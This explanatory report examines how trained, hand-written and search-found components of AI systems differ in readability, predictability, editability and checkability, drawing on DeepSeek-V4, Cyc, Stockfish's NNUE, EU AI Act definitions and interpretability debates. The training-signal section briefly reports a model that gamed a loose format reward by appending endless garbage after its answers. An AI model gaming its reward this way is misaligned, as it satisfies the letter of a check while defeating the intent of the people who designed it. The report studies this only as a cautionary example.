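# Trained, hand-written and search-found parts of AI systems, and what each allows people to inspect and control

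## Three ways to make a part of an AI system

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that produces predictions, text, recommendations or decisions with some independence from the people who run it. Engineers assemble it from components, each with an identifiable job, such as judging a chess position, filtering posts or finding the cars in a camera image. People write some components as code, rules or plain text. Automated search finds others by comparing candidates and keeping the best one. Gradient descent, which adjusts numbers a little at a time to reduce an error, produces the rest, including the large neural networks behind current chatbots.

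How a component is made affects whether people can understand, change and check it. Many people assume that hand-written parts are transparent and trained parts are opaque. Ten cases, from chess engines to driverless cars, test that assumption, because in each one engineers replaced one kind of component with another or combined several kinds.

### One small problem, solved three ways

A person who knows some arithmetic can find the number w for which w times 2 equals 6 by dividing 6 by 2 and writing down 3. That 3 is a very small hand-written component, and the person can explain why they chose it.

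An automated search needs a list of candidates and a way to score them. A convenient score is the squared error, (2w − 6)², which is zero for the right answer and grows as the answer gets worse. A program that tries the whole numbers from 0 to 5 gets errors of 36, 16, 4, 0, 4 and 16, and keeps 3. This works without anyone having to know how to divide, but the result can be no better than the best candidate on the list. Given only the candidates 0, 2.5 and 5, the same program would return 2.5.

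Gradient descent uses the same squared error, but it starts from a single guess and improves it. The gradient is the slope of the error, meaning how fast the error rises as w rises, and for this problem calculus gives it as 4 × (2w − 6). Start at w = 1:

- The squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16.
- The gradient is 4 × (2 − 6) = −16. The minus sign means that the error falls as w rises, so w should go up.
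- The new w is the old w minus the step size times the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, that is 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6.

The error has dropped from 16 to 0.64. The next two steps give 2.92 and 2.984, and each further step removes four fifths of the remaining distance to 3. The procedure never reaches exactly 3, so a person has to decide when it is close enough. A person also has to pick the step size. With a step size of 0.3, the first step overshoots to 5.8, and the errors keep growing from there.

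In a neural network, w is called a weight. The larger of the two language models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights, but the principle is the same. In either case, a number alone doesn't show where it came from. A 3 that a person worked out is identical to a 3 that a search found.

### Two meanings of "search"

A chess program also searches when it looks through thousands of continuations before it moves. This run-time search produces a move and leaves the program unchanged. Search that builds a component happens earlier and produces something that people then install.

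Writers on AI use "search" both for something a system does while it runs and for a way of making one. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing power, and his examples of search are chess and Go programs that look ahead during play. Alex Flint's essay *Search versus design* uses the word for any process that evaluates many possible artifacts against an objective, with gradient descent as its main example.

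This report keeps gradient descent separate for a practical reason, although Flint's usage is reasonable. Gradient descent needs numbers that can change smoothly, because otherwise it has no slope to follow. A procedure that only compares candidates can work on anything it can score, including lines of program code, so it can return something a person can read. The term "search-found component" therefore covers only what such gradient-free procedures select or compute.

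### Taking an assistant apart

A present-day AI assistant contains parts of every kind.

| Part | Job | Usual origin |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into the pieces that the network processes | A counting procedure, run on text that people chose |
| Architecture | Fixes which calculations the network performs, and in what order | People design it and try out variants |
| Weights | Supply the numbers for those calculations | Gradient descent, on data that people chose |
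| Optimizer | Turns each gradient into a change in the weights | People write the rule |
| Training signal | Scores the network's outputs during training | Written checks, trained judges or both |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions ahead of the user's message | People write it in ordinary language |
| Tool code | Carries out web searches, calculations and file edits | Ordinary software |
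| Filters | Block or flag certain requests and answers | Word lists, written rules or trained classifiers |

Few of the parts in these rows were made in only one way. Engineers speak of "training" a tokenizer, for example, but the usual method, byte-pair encoding, uses no gradients. The program starts with single characters or bytes, merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often into a new piece, and repeats until the list of pieces is long enough. *Adaptive Frequency Threshold Byte Pair Encoding* (2026) built its tokenizers from 10 gigabytes of text and used the same text for each competing method, so that any difference would be due to the method. People choose the text and the merging rule, the counts determine the pieces, and the result is a list that anyone can print out.

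The weights are the part of an AI system most fully produced by training, but human choices still shape them a good deal. *Olmo 3* (2025) used a separately curated dataset for each stage of training its language model, with more emphasis on mathematics, code and reasoning in the later stages. It also included instructions and worked-out reasoning in the data to prepare the model for later training.

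By contrast, people design a model's architecture, and training sets the weights within it. DeepSeek-V4 uses both a trained and a hand-written method for the same job. The model divides much of its work among many sub-networks called experts. In most layers, scores that depend on trained weights determine which experts process each piece of text. In the first few layers, a fixed formula written by the designers selects the experts using only the piece's number in the tokenizer's list. Anyone with the formula can work out by hand which experts will process a given piece in those layers, but not what those experts will do with it.

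The optimizer is a more elaborate version of "subtract 0.1 times the gradient". DeepSeek-V4 uses one called Muon, which averages recent gradients and then evens out the result so that no single direction dominates the update. The rule fits in a few lines of code, but in *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe its behaviour in training as still "poorly understood" in theory, and they set out to prove how fast it converges. Engineers have modified Muon without waiting for such a proof. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developers made it treat each of the network's attention heads (units that relate one piece of text to others) separately, and they kept the change after seeing that it did better. People wrote the whole rule, but trial and error played a large part in choosing it.

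A short written rule used as a training signal can have effects its writers did not expect. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for correct answers and another for correct format. One version of the format rule required only that the model mark off its thinking with tags. Responses kept getting longer while the reward stayed flat, and the researchers found in the raw text that the model was adding endless garbage after its answer, which the rule did not forbid. A stricter version fixed this by also requiring a marked-off answer and a proper stop straight after it. The training signal can also come from a network. DeepSeek, for example, trained its specialist models with guidance from reward models, which score outputs against particular success criteria.

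The last three rows of the table describe parts of the harness, the software around the model. The system prompt differs from the other two because its effect depends on how the trained weights respond to its words. Anyone can read the prompt, but the text shows only part of how it works.

### Flint's argument about design

Flint's essay gives a reason to expect trouble from components that nobody wrote. Flint argues that when people engineer something, they also build an account of it. For example, a programmer writes a messy stretch of code, then splits it into functions, each with a description such as "finds the lowest point of this curve". The programmer can then forget the details and remember the description. Flint calls a description that is both simple and accurate a helpful story, and calls the artifact plus its story an abstraction layer. An artifact is comprehensible if it is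 made of parts that are themselves comprehensible, all the way down, with only a limited amount of glue at each level. A car meets this definition, but a tree still does not after centuries of botany.

Search has no such carving step, because trial and error works equally well on a tangle. Most of the possible artifacts that do a given job are tangles, so a process that selects only for performance will almost always produce one. Flint's example is a network trained to sort lists of whole numbers that passes every test its makers can think of. Those tests always have a longest list and a largest number. Before trusting the network with lives on inputs beyond those limits, Flint would want to take it apart and understand it piece by piece. A person who writes a sorting program gains that understanding while writing it.

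The argument is about tendencies, and Flint concedes exceptions. Programmers who keep building without tidying up also produce tangles. An image classifier's behavior is simple to describe (a picture goes in, "dog" or "cat" comes out), even though its inner workings are not. Flint also discusses the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who uses automated search to build optimal rule lists, short chains of "if this, then predict that" that a person can read at a glance. The readability of what a search finds therefore seems to depend on whether anyone restricted the search to readable candidates or rewarded readability, and ordinary training does neither.

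Adding an explanation afterwards is harder. Flint examines one attempt, in which researchers trained medical networks so that a decision tree could imitate their outputs. On one task, the tree and the network agreed on about 85 to 90% of test examples. The tree is simple, but it misdescribes the network in the remaining cases, which are the ones a doctor would most want explained.

### The bitter lesson

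Despite these advantages of design, engineers keep replacing designed parts with trained ones. The usual explanation comes from Sutton, who sees the same pattern across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but then progress levels off. Eventually someone overtakes them with a general method that uses more computation, which keeps getting cheaper. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive run-time search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go followed the same course about 20 years later, with learning from self-play added. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

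The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. According to AI100's *SQ12. Does it appear “building in how we think” works* (2021), a report by a Stanford study panel, he objected that every one of these successes also took a lot of human ingenuity. The panel sided with neither man and suggested that deep learning's dominance might be coming to an end, but it did not end. Brooks's point still holds, because people still design the architecture, write the optimizer and choose the data, as the table above shows.

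Newer evidence is also mixed. Tang and colleagues say their results confirm the bitter lesson. Their model with 104 billion parameters (roughly, weights) needed a hand-designed reward before it would lay out its reasoning clearly and verify its own answers, while their trillion-parameter model learned to do both without one. This gives Sutton some support, though the larger model's training still included the strict format rule and several hand-planned stages. Sutton is unsure whether language models count as an example of the lesson. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he grants that they use massive computation but also calls them "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", since they learn from what people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

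The bitter lesson is about which methods perform best, and Sutton's examples don't show whether anyone could inspect the resulting systems. But he also calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and urges researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. If he is right, Flint's simple and accurate story may not exist for a sufficiently capable system, whoever or whatever made it. Cyc, a huge body of knowledge written by hand, helps show whether opacity comes from training or from the sheer amount learned.

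### The line in European law

The distinction between written and learned parts also matters in law. Much of the European Union's AI Act applies only to products that count as an "AI system". In the text published by the European Commission, *Article 3* defines this as a machine-based system with some autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and *Recital 12* excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, but the definition is unchanged in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

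The EU AI Act covers some hand-written systems and excludes some trained ones. Under Recital 12, "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" count as AI, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example. Doctors supplied the knowledge in those systems, but the programs combined it to reach conclusions about patients the rules did not specifically mention. The Commission also excludes some trained components from the definition, such as machine-learning models that speed up calculations about clouds in a physics-based weather forecast.

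The guidelines are not binding, and their examples are hard to reconcile. They list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques but exclude a chess program that uses minimax, a standard run-time search method, with a hand-written way of judging positions. They treat medical expert systems as AI in one paragraph and mention "non-AI medical device expert systems" in another. The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically. The legal test starts with who wrote the rules, but what the program does with them matters at least as much.

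### Four questions for every case

Knowing only how a part was made therefore answers few legal or engineering questions. Asking four separate questions about the part is more useful, since it can do well on one and badly on another.

A component is readable if a person can follow it line by line. Muon's update rule, a tokenizer's list and a system prompt are readable, but a table of 1.6 trillion weights is not.

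The stronger test of whether a person understands a component is whether they can predict, from reading it, what it will do in a new situation. Flint gives an example of failing this test. While writing a small program that used one of Google's cloud services, Flint got back the error code for "forbidden", took it for a login problem, as convention suggests, and spent some time on the wrong fix. The service also returned that code for projects that did not exist yet. Flint's simple explanation was wrong even though every part involved was ordinary written software.

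An edit to one place in the code may still affect behaviours that people did not mean to change. In the teaching library *OpenLanguageModel* (2026), the attention mechanism, which lets a network relate one word to another, takes up one line of the model's definition. A student can replace that line without changing any other code, but the new design needs new weights, and after retraining any of the model's answers may differ. By contrast, deleting a word from a filter's block list changes only how the filter treats text containing that word.

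People can sometimes check a component, before use or while it runs, without reading it. They can check any proposed answer to the problem of w by multiplying it by 2. Testing can't prove that Flint's sorting network will always work, but a few lines of code can check that each list it returns is in order and contains the same numbers as the original, and reject any list that fails.

A hand-written constraint can sometimes guarantee a property of trained numbers that nobody has read. DeepSeek-V4 passes several parallel streams of signal from layer to layer, and trained weights determine how the streams mix. In an earlier design without constraints on the mixing, training often became unstable. The designers therefore force every mixing table to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that each add up to 1. A table like that cannot enlarge the signal, and combining two of them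 gives another table of the same kind, so the limit holds for any number of layers. It also holds for any weights that gradient descent finds, apart from a small error that remains because the program enforcing the constraint stops after 20 rounds of adjustment. The guarantee covers the size of a signal inside the network but implies nothing about what the model will write.

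## Cyc: knowledge written by hand

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to write down common sense, one logical statement at a time. The project, called Cyc (from "encyclopedia"), began at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. The philosopher Jack Copeland (1997), in *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*, puts its initial budget at $50 million. The company Cycorp took it over in the mid-1990s. Trained classifiers did a few minor jobs in Cyc, but people wrote its knowledge base, so we can look there for opacity that gradient descent did not cause.

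Lenat's team started with encyclopedia articles but soon decided that the facts missing from them were more useful. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples such as that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Lenat thought programs kept failing because they lacked such facts.

Lenat wanted the knowledge written by hand because he thought a program needs common sense to understand text, and so can't get its common sense by reading. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", for example, "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. He was sure that word statistics would never settle such sentences, though trained language models now handle them routinely. His plan was to have people type in about a million statements, after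 which the program would know enough to read the rest for itself, starting in the mid-1990s.

### One inference, step by step

Cyc's language, CycL, puts each statement in brackets with the relation first. Here are two of its statements about Canada, slightly simplified:

```
(isa Manitoba CanadianProvince)

(implies (isa ?X CanadianProvince)
         (geopoliticalSubdivision Canada ?X))
```

The first means that Manitoba is a Canadian province. The second is a rule that if ?X is a Canadian province, then ?X is a political subdivision of Canada, whatever ?X stands for. When a user asks for Canada's subdivisions, the program looks for values for ?X. Manitoba fits, so the program puts it into the second half of the rule and gets `(geopoliticalSubdivision Canada Manitoba)`, which nobody typed in. It can then print both steps and the part of the knowledge base each came from.

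Most common sense has exceptions, so Cyc treats most statements as true by default. If it contains the statements that birds fly and that Pingu is a bird, it concludes that Pingu flies. If someone then adds that Pingu is a penguin, it withdraws the conclusion. Statements also belong to contexts, which Cyc's developers call microtheories. One of Lenat's examples is that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. This isn't true during heart surgery or in total darkness, so each of these situations needs a context with its own assumptions.

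### What a reader could predict

Anyone who reads the two lines about Canada can predict the answer about Manitoba, but answers were much harder to predict when they drew on statements that different people had written for different purposes.

Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue. Its developers had entered that bronze stays bronze whether it is solid or liquid, but had not thought to enter that a statue has to keep roughly its original shape, so the program applied the rule about bronze to the whole statue. Every statement it used was readable and true. A person reading the list would probably not notice the missing statement, because people who see the word "statue" supply that fact without trying.

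Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford University, found many such gaps when he visited the project in 1994. According to a forum post, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine* (2001), Cyc contained the fact that bread is food but not the fact that bread isn't a drink. It also had no link between hunger and starvation, and it covered the earth's atmosphere but not the fact that the sky is blue. Whether it could answer a question seemed to depend on whether someone had entered that particular fact. A second account of the visit, *CYC: Building HAL*, describes the system as unstable outside a narrow range. To predict an answer, a reader would have needed to know which facts were missing from a million statements as well as which were present.

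Cyc also produced surprising results by combining statements. When it was used to work out how terrorists might attack the Hoover Dam, it generated a scenario in which a school of 1,000 trained dolphins carried explosives.

Checking one of Cyc's answers afterwards was much easier than predicting it. Lenat and Marcus (2023) make this their main case for the approach in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. They argue that the full chain of reasoning is always available and that people can audit where each step's knowledge came from. Lenat was defending his life's work, but one well-documented application supports him. From 2007, doctors at the Cleveland Clinic typed questions about heart patients, and Cyc offered its readings of each phrase. The doctor clicked on the ones that matched what they meant, and the program assembled a formal query, so the doctor could catch a misreading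 before the query ran. Cyc could also lay out the justification for an answer as a chain of logic, which let the doctor catch a bad inference.

### Keeping a million statements in order

By 1995, after about 100 person-years of work, Cyc held roughly a million hand-written statements built from about 100,000 concepts.

At first, each statement in Cyc carried a numerical certainty, such as 0.99982, which caused one of the project's worst problems. Nobody really knew these figures, so the team made them up. Builders of such systems tend to adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place until one rule ranks just above another. With dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, the scheme became unmanageable. In effect, the team had made a table of weights by hand, and making it by hand had not made it easier to work with. They replaced most of the numbers with plain comparisons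 ("this statement is less likely than that one") and had the program weigh arguments for and against a conclusion.

Cyc's original format couldn't easily express "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize", or a statement about another statement. The team moved to a richer logic, and around 1990 began re-entering old material in it. With the new logic, the program could no longer find every conclusion that follows from its statements. Lenat knowingly accepted this to gain expressiveness and speed.

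General reasoning over so many statements was slow, so programmers added specialised reasoning modules, each quick at one kind of problem. Cyc had two in 1986, 20 in 1990 and eventually more than 1,100, with further modules to select which should run. By 2007 the developers had noticed that the most general module was so slow that Cyc ran faster without it, and they later switched it off. A user could adjust over 150 settings for a single query. The choice of modules and settings affects which answers Cyc gives, but people can't see those choices by reading the statements.

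People could edit Cyc locally, which is an advantage over a trained network. Someone could repair the melted statue by adding a sentence about shape. But a change to a general statement can have wide effects. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, which make almost 500,000 pairs. A single assertion that different professions rarely overlap replaced separate statements for each pair, such as "surgeons are rarely masons", so a careless change to it could affect all the pairs. Default reasoning makes editing harder still. In ordinary logic a new statement can only add conclusions, whereas in Cyc it can also remove old ones, as it did for the penguin.

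Choosing the right context for a statement also took skill. By 2010 there were more than 20,000 contexts, some of them 50 levels down in the hierarchy, and a trained specialist could need several minutes to choose one. In anonymous posts, former employees have described subsystems written 20 years apart that did the same job, with nothing to show which one still worked. One of them wrote that programmers under deadline sometimes hand-coded a special procedure to produce an answer that Lenat believed the program had derived from general principles. If so, even the printed reasoning could mislead readers about how much common sense was behind an answer.

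### How it ended

Lenat kept pushing back the date when Cyc would start learning by reading. He had planned on the mid-1990s, but in 1995 he hoped it would happen in the following ten years. In 2001 he expected Cyc to match a typical person's knowledge by 2007, with 100 million statements. But turning English into CycL remained difficult. In 2006 a method that combined statistical parsing with Cyc's own checks produced correct statements only about half the time.

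Cycorp began a commercial push in 2016, and Lenat told MIT Technology Review that part of the reason was "the doneness of Cyc" (*An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, 2016). He died in 2023. In *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Yuxi Liu estimates that Cyc grew to about 30 million statements and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of labour, and concludes that the project failed. It clearly did fail as a route to general intelligence, but Cycorp stayed profitable by building specialised systems for hospitals, banks and government agencies.

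Hardly anyone outside Cycorp had access to Cyc's human-readable statements. The company published a partial version in 2001 and withdrew it in 2017, and it kept the way Cyc's modules work together a trade secret. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this lack of access may be why Cyc had so little influence on other researchers. The lack of access also means much of the evidence about Cyc's behaviour is anecdotal.

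### Is training to blame, or the amount?

At ten seconds a statement, one person would need about 40 working years to read Cyc through once. So a system can become too large for one person to read even if it isn't trained by gradient descent. Size was not the only reason Cyc became hard to understand, because old code and commercial deadlines played a part too. But unlike a table of weights, Cyc still offered a printed derivation for an answer and a sentence someone could edit when the derivation was wrong.

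In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) says he thinks even small hand-written models are less interpretable than readers assume. His example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the sidewalk and make it slippery. The diagram seems clear because of its labels, but the mathematics doesn't use them. The same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, and through them someone's sleep and next day's work. If random strings replaced the labels, the model would behave the same, but a reader could no longer tell what it described. For Wentworth, interpretability means connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world. A label reading "tree" doesn't establish that connection, because someone still has to check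 that the part it names responds to trees.

For example, Lenat's earlier program AM, from 1976, explored mathematics by combining concepts. When it arrived at prime numbers, it filed them under a name like "concept-421". Lenat recognized the entry and renamed it, so the understanding came from him and not from the program. Cyc's labels were somewhat more useful, since they helped dozens of authors write about the same thing, and they are decent evidence of what those authors meant. But as the melted statue shows, the program's conclusions can be far from what its authors meant.

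Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, reviewed Wentworth's essay and agreed with its point but not its title. A method that solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters is easier to understand than one that needs 5,000, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, people will understand neither. Byrnes would have accepted the weaker claim that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too". Another commenter added that very small models are available only when people already understand a process well enough to constrain it, as in a physics experiment, or when the data are too noisy to support anything more detailed, but common sense meets neither condition.

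The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn goes further in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), arguing that large trained networks are hard to read mainly because of what they model. In 1a3orn's view, people can write about anything, real or imagined, so a system that predicts all human text as well as OpenAI's GPT-4 would have to represent nearly the whole world, and its representations would be hard to follow whatever they were made of. 1a3orn even thinks that big tables of numbers are the easiest brain-like systems to study, since anyone with the file can read every value and repeat every calculation, which nobody can do with a living brain. Researchers have already worked out what some parts of trained networks do.

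This is a prediction, and Cyc supports it only in part. Cyc was hard to predict at 30 million statements, even though its knowledge of the world was far patchier than GPT-4's, so a hand-written system as broad as GPT-4 would probably be hard to predict too. But nobody has built one to compare.

### Byrnes's dilemma and Legg's theorem

In 2025 Byrnes returned to the subject, asking people who blame the trouble on enormous tables of numbers whether the human-written source code of a general AI contains facts such as "tires are usually black". If it does, the code must also cover tires that aren't black, black tires covered in mud, and everything else in the world, which makes it too long and complicated for anyone to follow. Byrnes pointed to Cyc as an example. If the code doesn't contain such facts, it must define an algorithm that learns them. That algorithm might be short and clear, but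 so was the one that produced GPT-3, one of the systems people complain about.

One reader suggested a compromise between the two: a learning algorithm could store what it learns in a known format, so that people would at least know what kind of thing each of a billion entries was. Byrnes had partly anticipated this, arguing that in a giant unlabeled diagram, knowing that one numbered node connects to another with a strength of 0.034 doesn't help anyone.

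The theorem in Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), written before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind, is narrower than another reader suggested. The reader cited it as proof that the learned parts of AI systems must become harder to interpret as the systems improve.

Legg considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. The complexity of a sequence is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is a program that takes the digits so far and guesses the next one, and its complexity K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses. A predictor has learned a sequence if, from some point on, it never guesses wrong. The theorem is that if a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity n or less, then

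K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant that depends on neither n nor p.

The proof takes any predictor p and constructs a program that runs p, outputs the opposite of its guess, and repeats, so p gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong. The program is only a few lines longer than p, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p. Since p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must be more complex than n, and p can't be much simpler than the sequence. Legg also shows that a predictor only a little more complex than n is enough, so the bound is nearly exact.

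The theorem therefore rules out a short program that can learn all sequences up to a high complexity. This limits the second half of Byrnes's dilemma, where the learning algorithm is supposed to be simple. But K(p) measures the predictor's complexity before it has seen any data and excludes whatever it learns from the digits. A language model's weights are mostly learned from data, so the theorem sets no minimum on their complexity.

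The theorem also concerns predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some complexity. A program that always guesses 0 can learn a sequence with an arbitrarily complicated beginning, as long as only 0s follow. The sequences that force a predictor to be complex are practically impossible to compute. If some program can produce the nth digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n, one short, fixed predictor can learn the sequence, given unlimited time. That predictor would be far too slow to use, but it shows that the theorem's difficulty comes from sequences unlike anything an AI system is likely to meet.

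Length doesn't determine how easy something is to understand. Anyone can read any line in a list of a million unrelated facts. The Collatz rule is much shorter. It halves a whole number if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds one, and then repeats. As of 2025, nobody had proved whether every starting number eventually reaches 1.

Legg's second theorem limits what people can prove about extremely general predictors. In any consistent formal system able to express the claim, there is a level of complexity beyond which nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level, even when it does. Legg guesses that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices. The theorem does not rule out proofs of narrower claims, such as that a program never deletes a file.

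### Restricting how a system is built

The strongest answer to Byrnes came from security engineering. People who want a complicated artifact to be secure usually restrict how they build it from the start, rather than building it by any method that works and then trying to secure it. For example, it is easy to write a program that is certain to stop, but it may be impossible to find out whether an arbitrary program from the internet ever will. On this view, the main fault in current AI is that training guarantees so little about what it produces, and the number of weights is secondary.

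Byrnes largely accepted the examples, and DeepSeek's constraint on its mixing tables works this way. But it is hard to find a restriction that still leaves room for knowledge of the whole world. Cyc's developers began with a simple, rigid format, loosened it each time ordinary life didn't fit, and lost guarantees as they went. It may therefore be more useful to restrict a property that matters, such as which files a program can touch, than to restrict the form of all its knowledge.

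Some of the people who replied to Byrnes would accept a knowledge store that nobody can read, as long as the system's values are separate and legible. A system more capable than people will contain much that they don't understand anyway, while a statement of what it should aim for could be short. Today's language models don't have this division, because a single network holds both knowledge and values. Even with a clean division, the values would have to refer to things in the unreadable part. "Protect people" is a clear instruction only if the system's internal concept of a person picks out people, including in situations its designers never considered, and labeling the concept "people" doesn't guarantee that it does.

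## Stockfish: a chess engine that replaced its hand-written evaluation

Stockfish, a free chess engine developed by volunteers, judged positions by hand-written rules for years. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network to do the same job, and in 2023 they deleted the rules. They tested the changes over thousands of games. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that by April 2026 the engine had won 19 titles at the Top Chess Engine Championship, a contest between engines.

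### Looking ahead and scoring

A chess engine looks ahead through possible moves. It can rarely look as far as the end of the game, so it scores the positions it reaches. Stockfish looks ahead with a hand-written method called alpha-beta search.

Suppose White has two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The table gives the score in pawns of each resulting position, with higher numbers better for White.

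| White's move | Black's first reply | Black's second reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +5 |
| B | +1 | +8 |

The program starts with A. Black will pick the reply that is worse for White, so A is worth +3. The program then scores Black's first reply to B at +1. Black can hold White to +1 there, so B is worse than A, and the program skips the last position without scoring it. If Black had 30 replies to B, the program could skip the other 29 and still choose the same move as if it had scored them all. The saving depends on the order, because a program that started with B would have had to score all four positions.

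"Alpha" is the score that White is already sure of, here +3, and "beta" is the matching limit for Black. The method correctly finds the best move according to the scores, but the scores can be wrong. If the position scored +1 is really worth +6, B is the better move, but the program rejects it. Looking further ahead may correct the mistake if the later scores are right.

### A score made of named terms

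Stockfish's hand-written evaluation calculated a position's score as a sum. *Chess*, a set of university course notes (Cafiero, 2026), includes the middlegame part, which adds about ten named terms, including material, mobility, threats, passed pawns and king safety. Most of these terms are White's total minus Black's.

Stockfish's source code from 2022 shows how the evaluation terms are calculated. Most bonuses have one value for the middle game and another for the endgame, and the program blends them according to the material left. In the middle game, a knight with no useful squares to move to lowers its side's score by 62 points, in the program's internal units, while a knight with eight raises it by 37. A rook gets 18 points on a half-open file and 49 on a fully open one. The engine printed a table of 13 terms on request, with the figures for each side.

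Anyone who plays chess can follow this, but the terms are not independent. For king safety, the program first adds up a danger number. Each weak square near the king adds 183, for instance, and if the opponent has no queen the program subtracts 873. Above a small threshold, the middle-game penalty is

danger² / 4096.

At a danger of 1,000, the penalty is 244 points, and one more weak square adds 97. At a danger of 2,000, it adds 187. The penalty for a weak square therefore depends on everything else around the king. The danger number also includes the difference in mobility between the two sides, so a programmer who raised the bonus for active knights would also change king safety without editing the king-safety code.

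Experts chose the concepts, but the project tested them and tuned their values on Fishtest, a system that plays large numbers of games between versions of the engine on volunteers' computers. A reader can therefore see what the 183 does but not why it is 183 rather than 170. The mathematician Claude Shannon had warned in 1950, in a passage that Cafiero quotes, that "probably any chess principle can be contradicted by particular counterexamples", and tuning was the practical way to deal with these exceptions.

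A patient person could calculate any single score by hand. But no one could realistically predict the engine's move from the code, because the engine chooses it after comparing far more scores than anyone could check.

### A network that updates cheaply

The replacement is called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". Yu Nasu introduced it in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and Hisayori Noda brought it to Stockfish the following year, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Stockfish NNUE* page.

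The 2020 network starts from yes-or-no facts such as "this king is on g1 and there is a black knight on f6". With 64 squares for the king, 64 for the other piece and 10 kinds of other piece, there are 40,960 of these facts, and 64 more left over from shogi bring the total to 41,024. Each has a column of 256 numbers set by training. The program adds up the columns for the facts that are true on the board, which gives 256 totals. It does this once for each king, then passes the 512 totals through two layers of 32 units to produce a single score.

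About 10.5 million of the weights belong to the first step, and the rest of the network has fewer than 18,000. The first step is efficient because an ordinary move changes very few facts, so the program can update the totals instead of recalculating them. Suppose one total is 40, and the knight contributes 7 to it from its old square and 12 from its new one. The program subtracts 7 and adds 12 to get 45, without looking at any other piece. It has to recalculate a set of totals from scratch only when the king they refer to moves.

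Even so, the engine typically examined only about half as many positions per second with the network as without it, but the better scores more than made up for the lost speed. The developers had trained the network on the results of moderately deep searches from millions of positions, so it learned to estimate roughly what such a search would find without running one.

A person can look up what each weight in the first step refers to, including the king's square and the knight's. But the 256 totals aren't labeled, and reading the columns of weights doesn't reveal why the network prefers one position to another.

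### From hybrid to removal

The project measures progress in Elo, the rating system used for human players. If one player is rated d points above another, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts half.

| Elo difference | Expected score of the stronger side |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% |
| 93 | 63% |
| 250 | 81% |

The middle row matches the first big test. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports 60,000 games between the engine with the network and the engine without it. The version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. The developers added the network to the code on 6 August 2020, switched off by default.

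That same day they accepted a change that made the engine a hybrid of the network and the written evaluation. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020) records the contributor's reasoning, which was to use the network only when material was fairly balanced, because the written evaluation was faster, especially in lopsided positions. By 2022 the rule included a further check. If material was very uneven, the program tried the written evaluation first, then used the network if that score was not decisive.

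In July 2023 the developers removed the hand-written evaluation. According to their explanation, preserved in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, it made up about a quarter of the code and by then added about 2 Elo. They had played three tests of 100,000 games each. In the test with the largest loss, the version without the hand-written evaluation won 24,916 games and lost 25,592, a deficit of 676. They had also hoped to get ideas for new network inputs from the old code, but hadn't.

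Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases* gives the project's other well-known figure, that the hand-written evaluation was about 250 Elo weaker than the network. Unlike the first figure, this one measures the loss from using the hand-written evaluation everywhere. The 2023 engine used it only where the game was nearly decided, and there it hardly mattered which component scored the position.

### What the users lost

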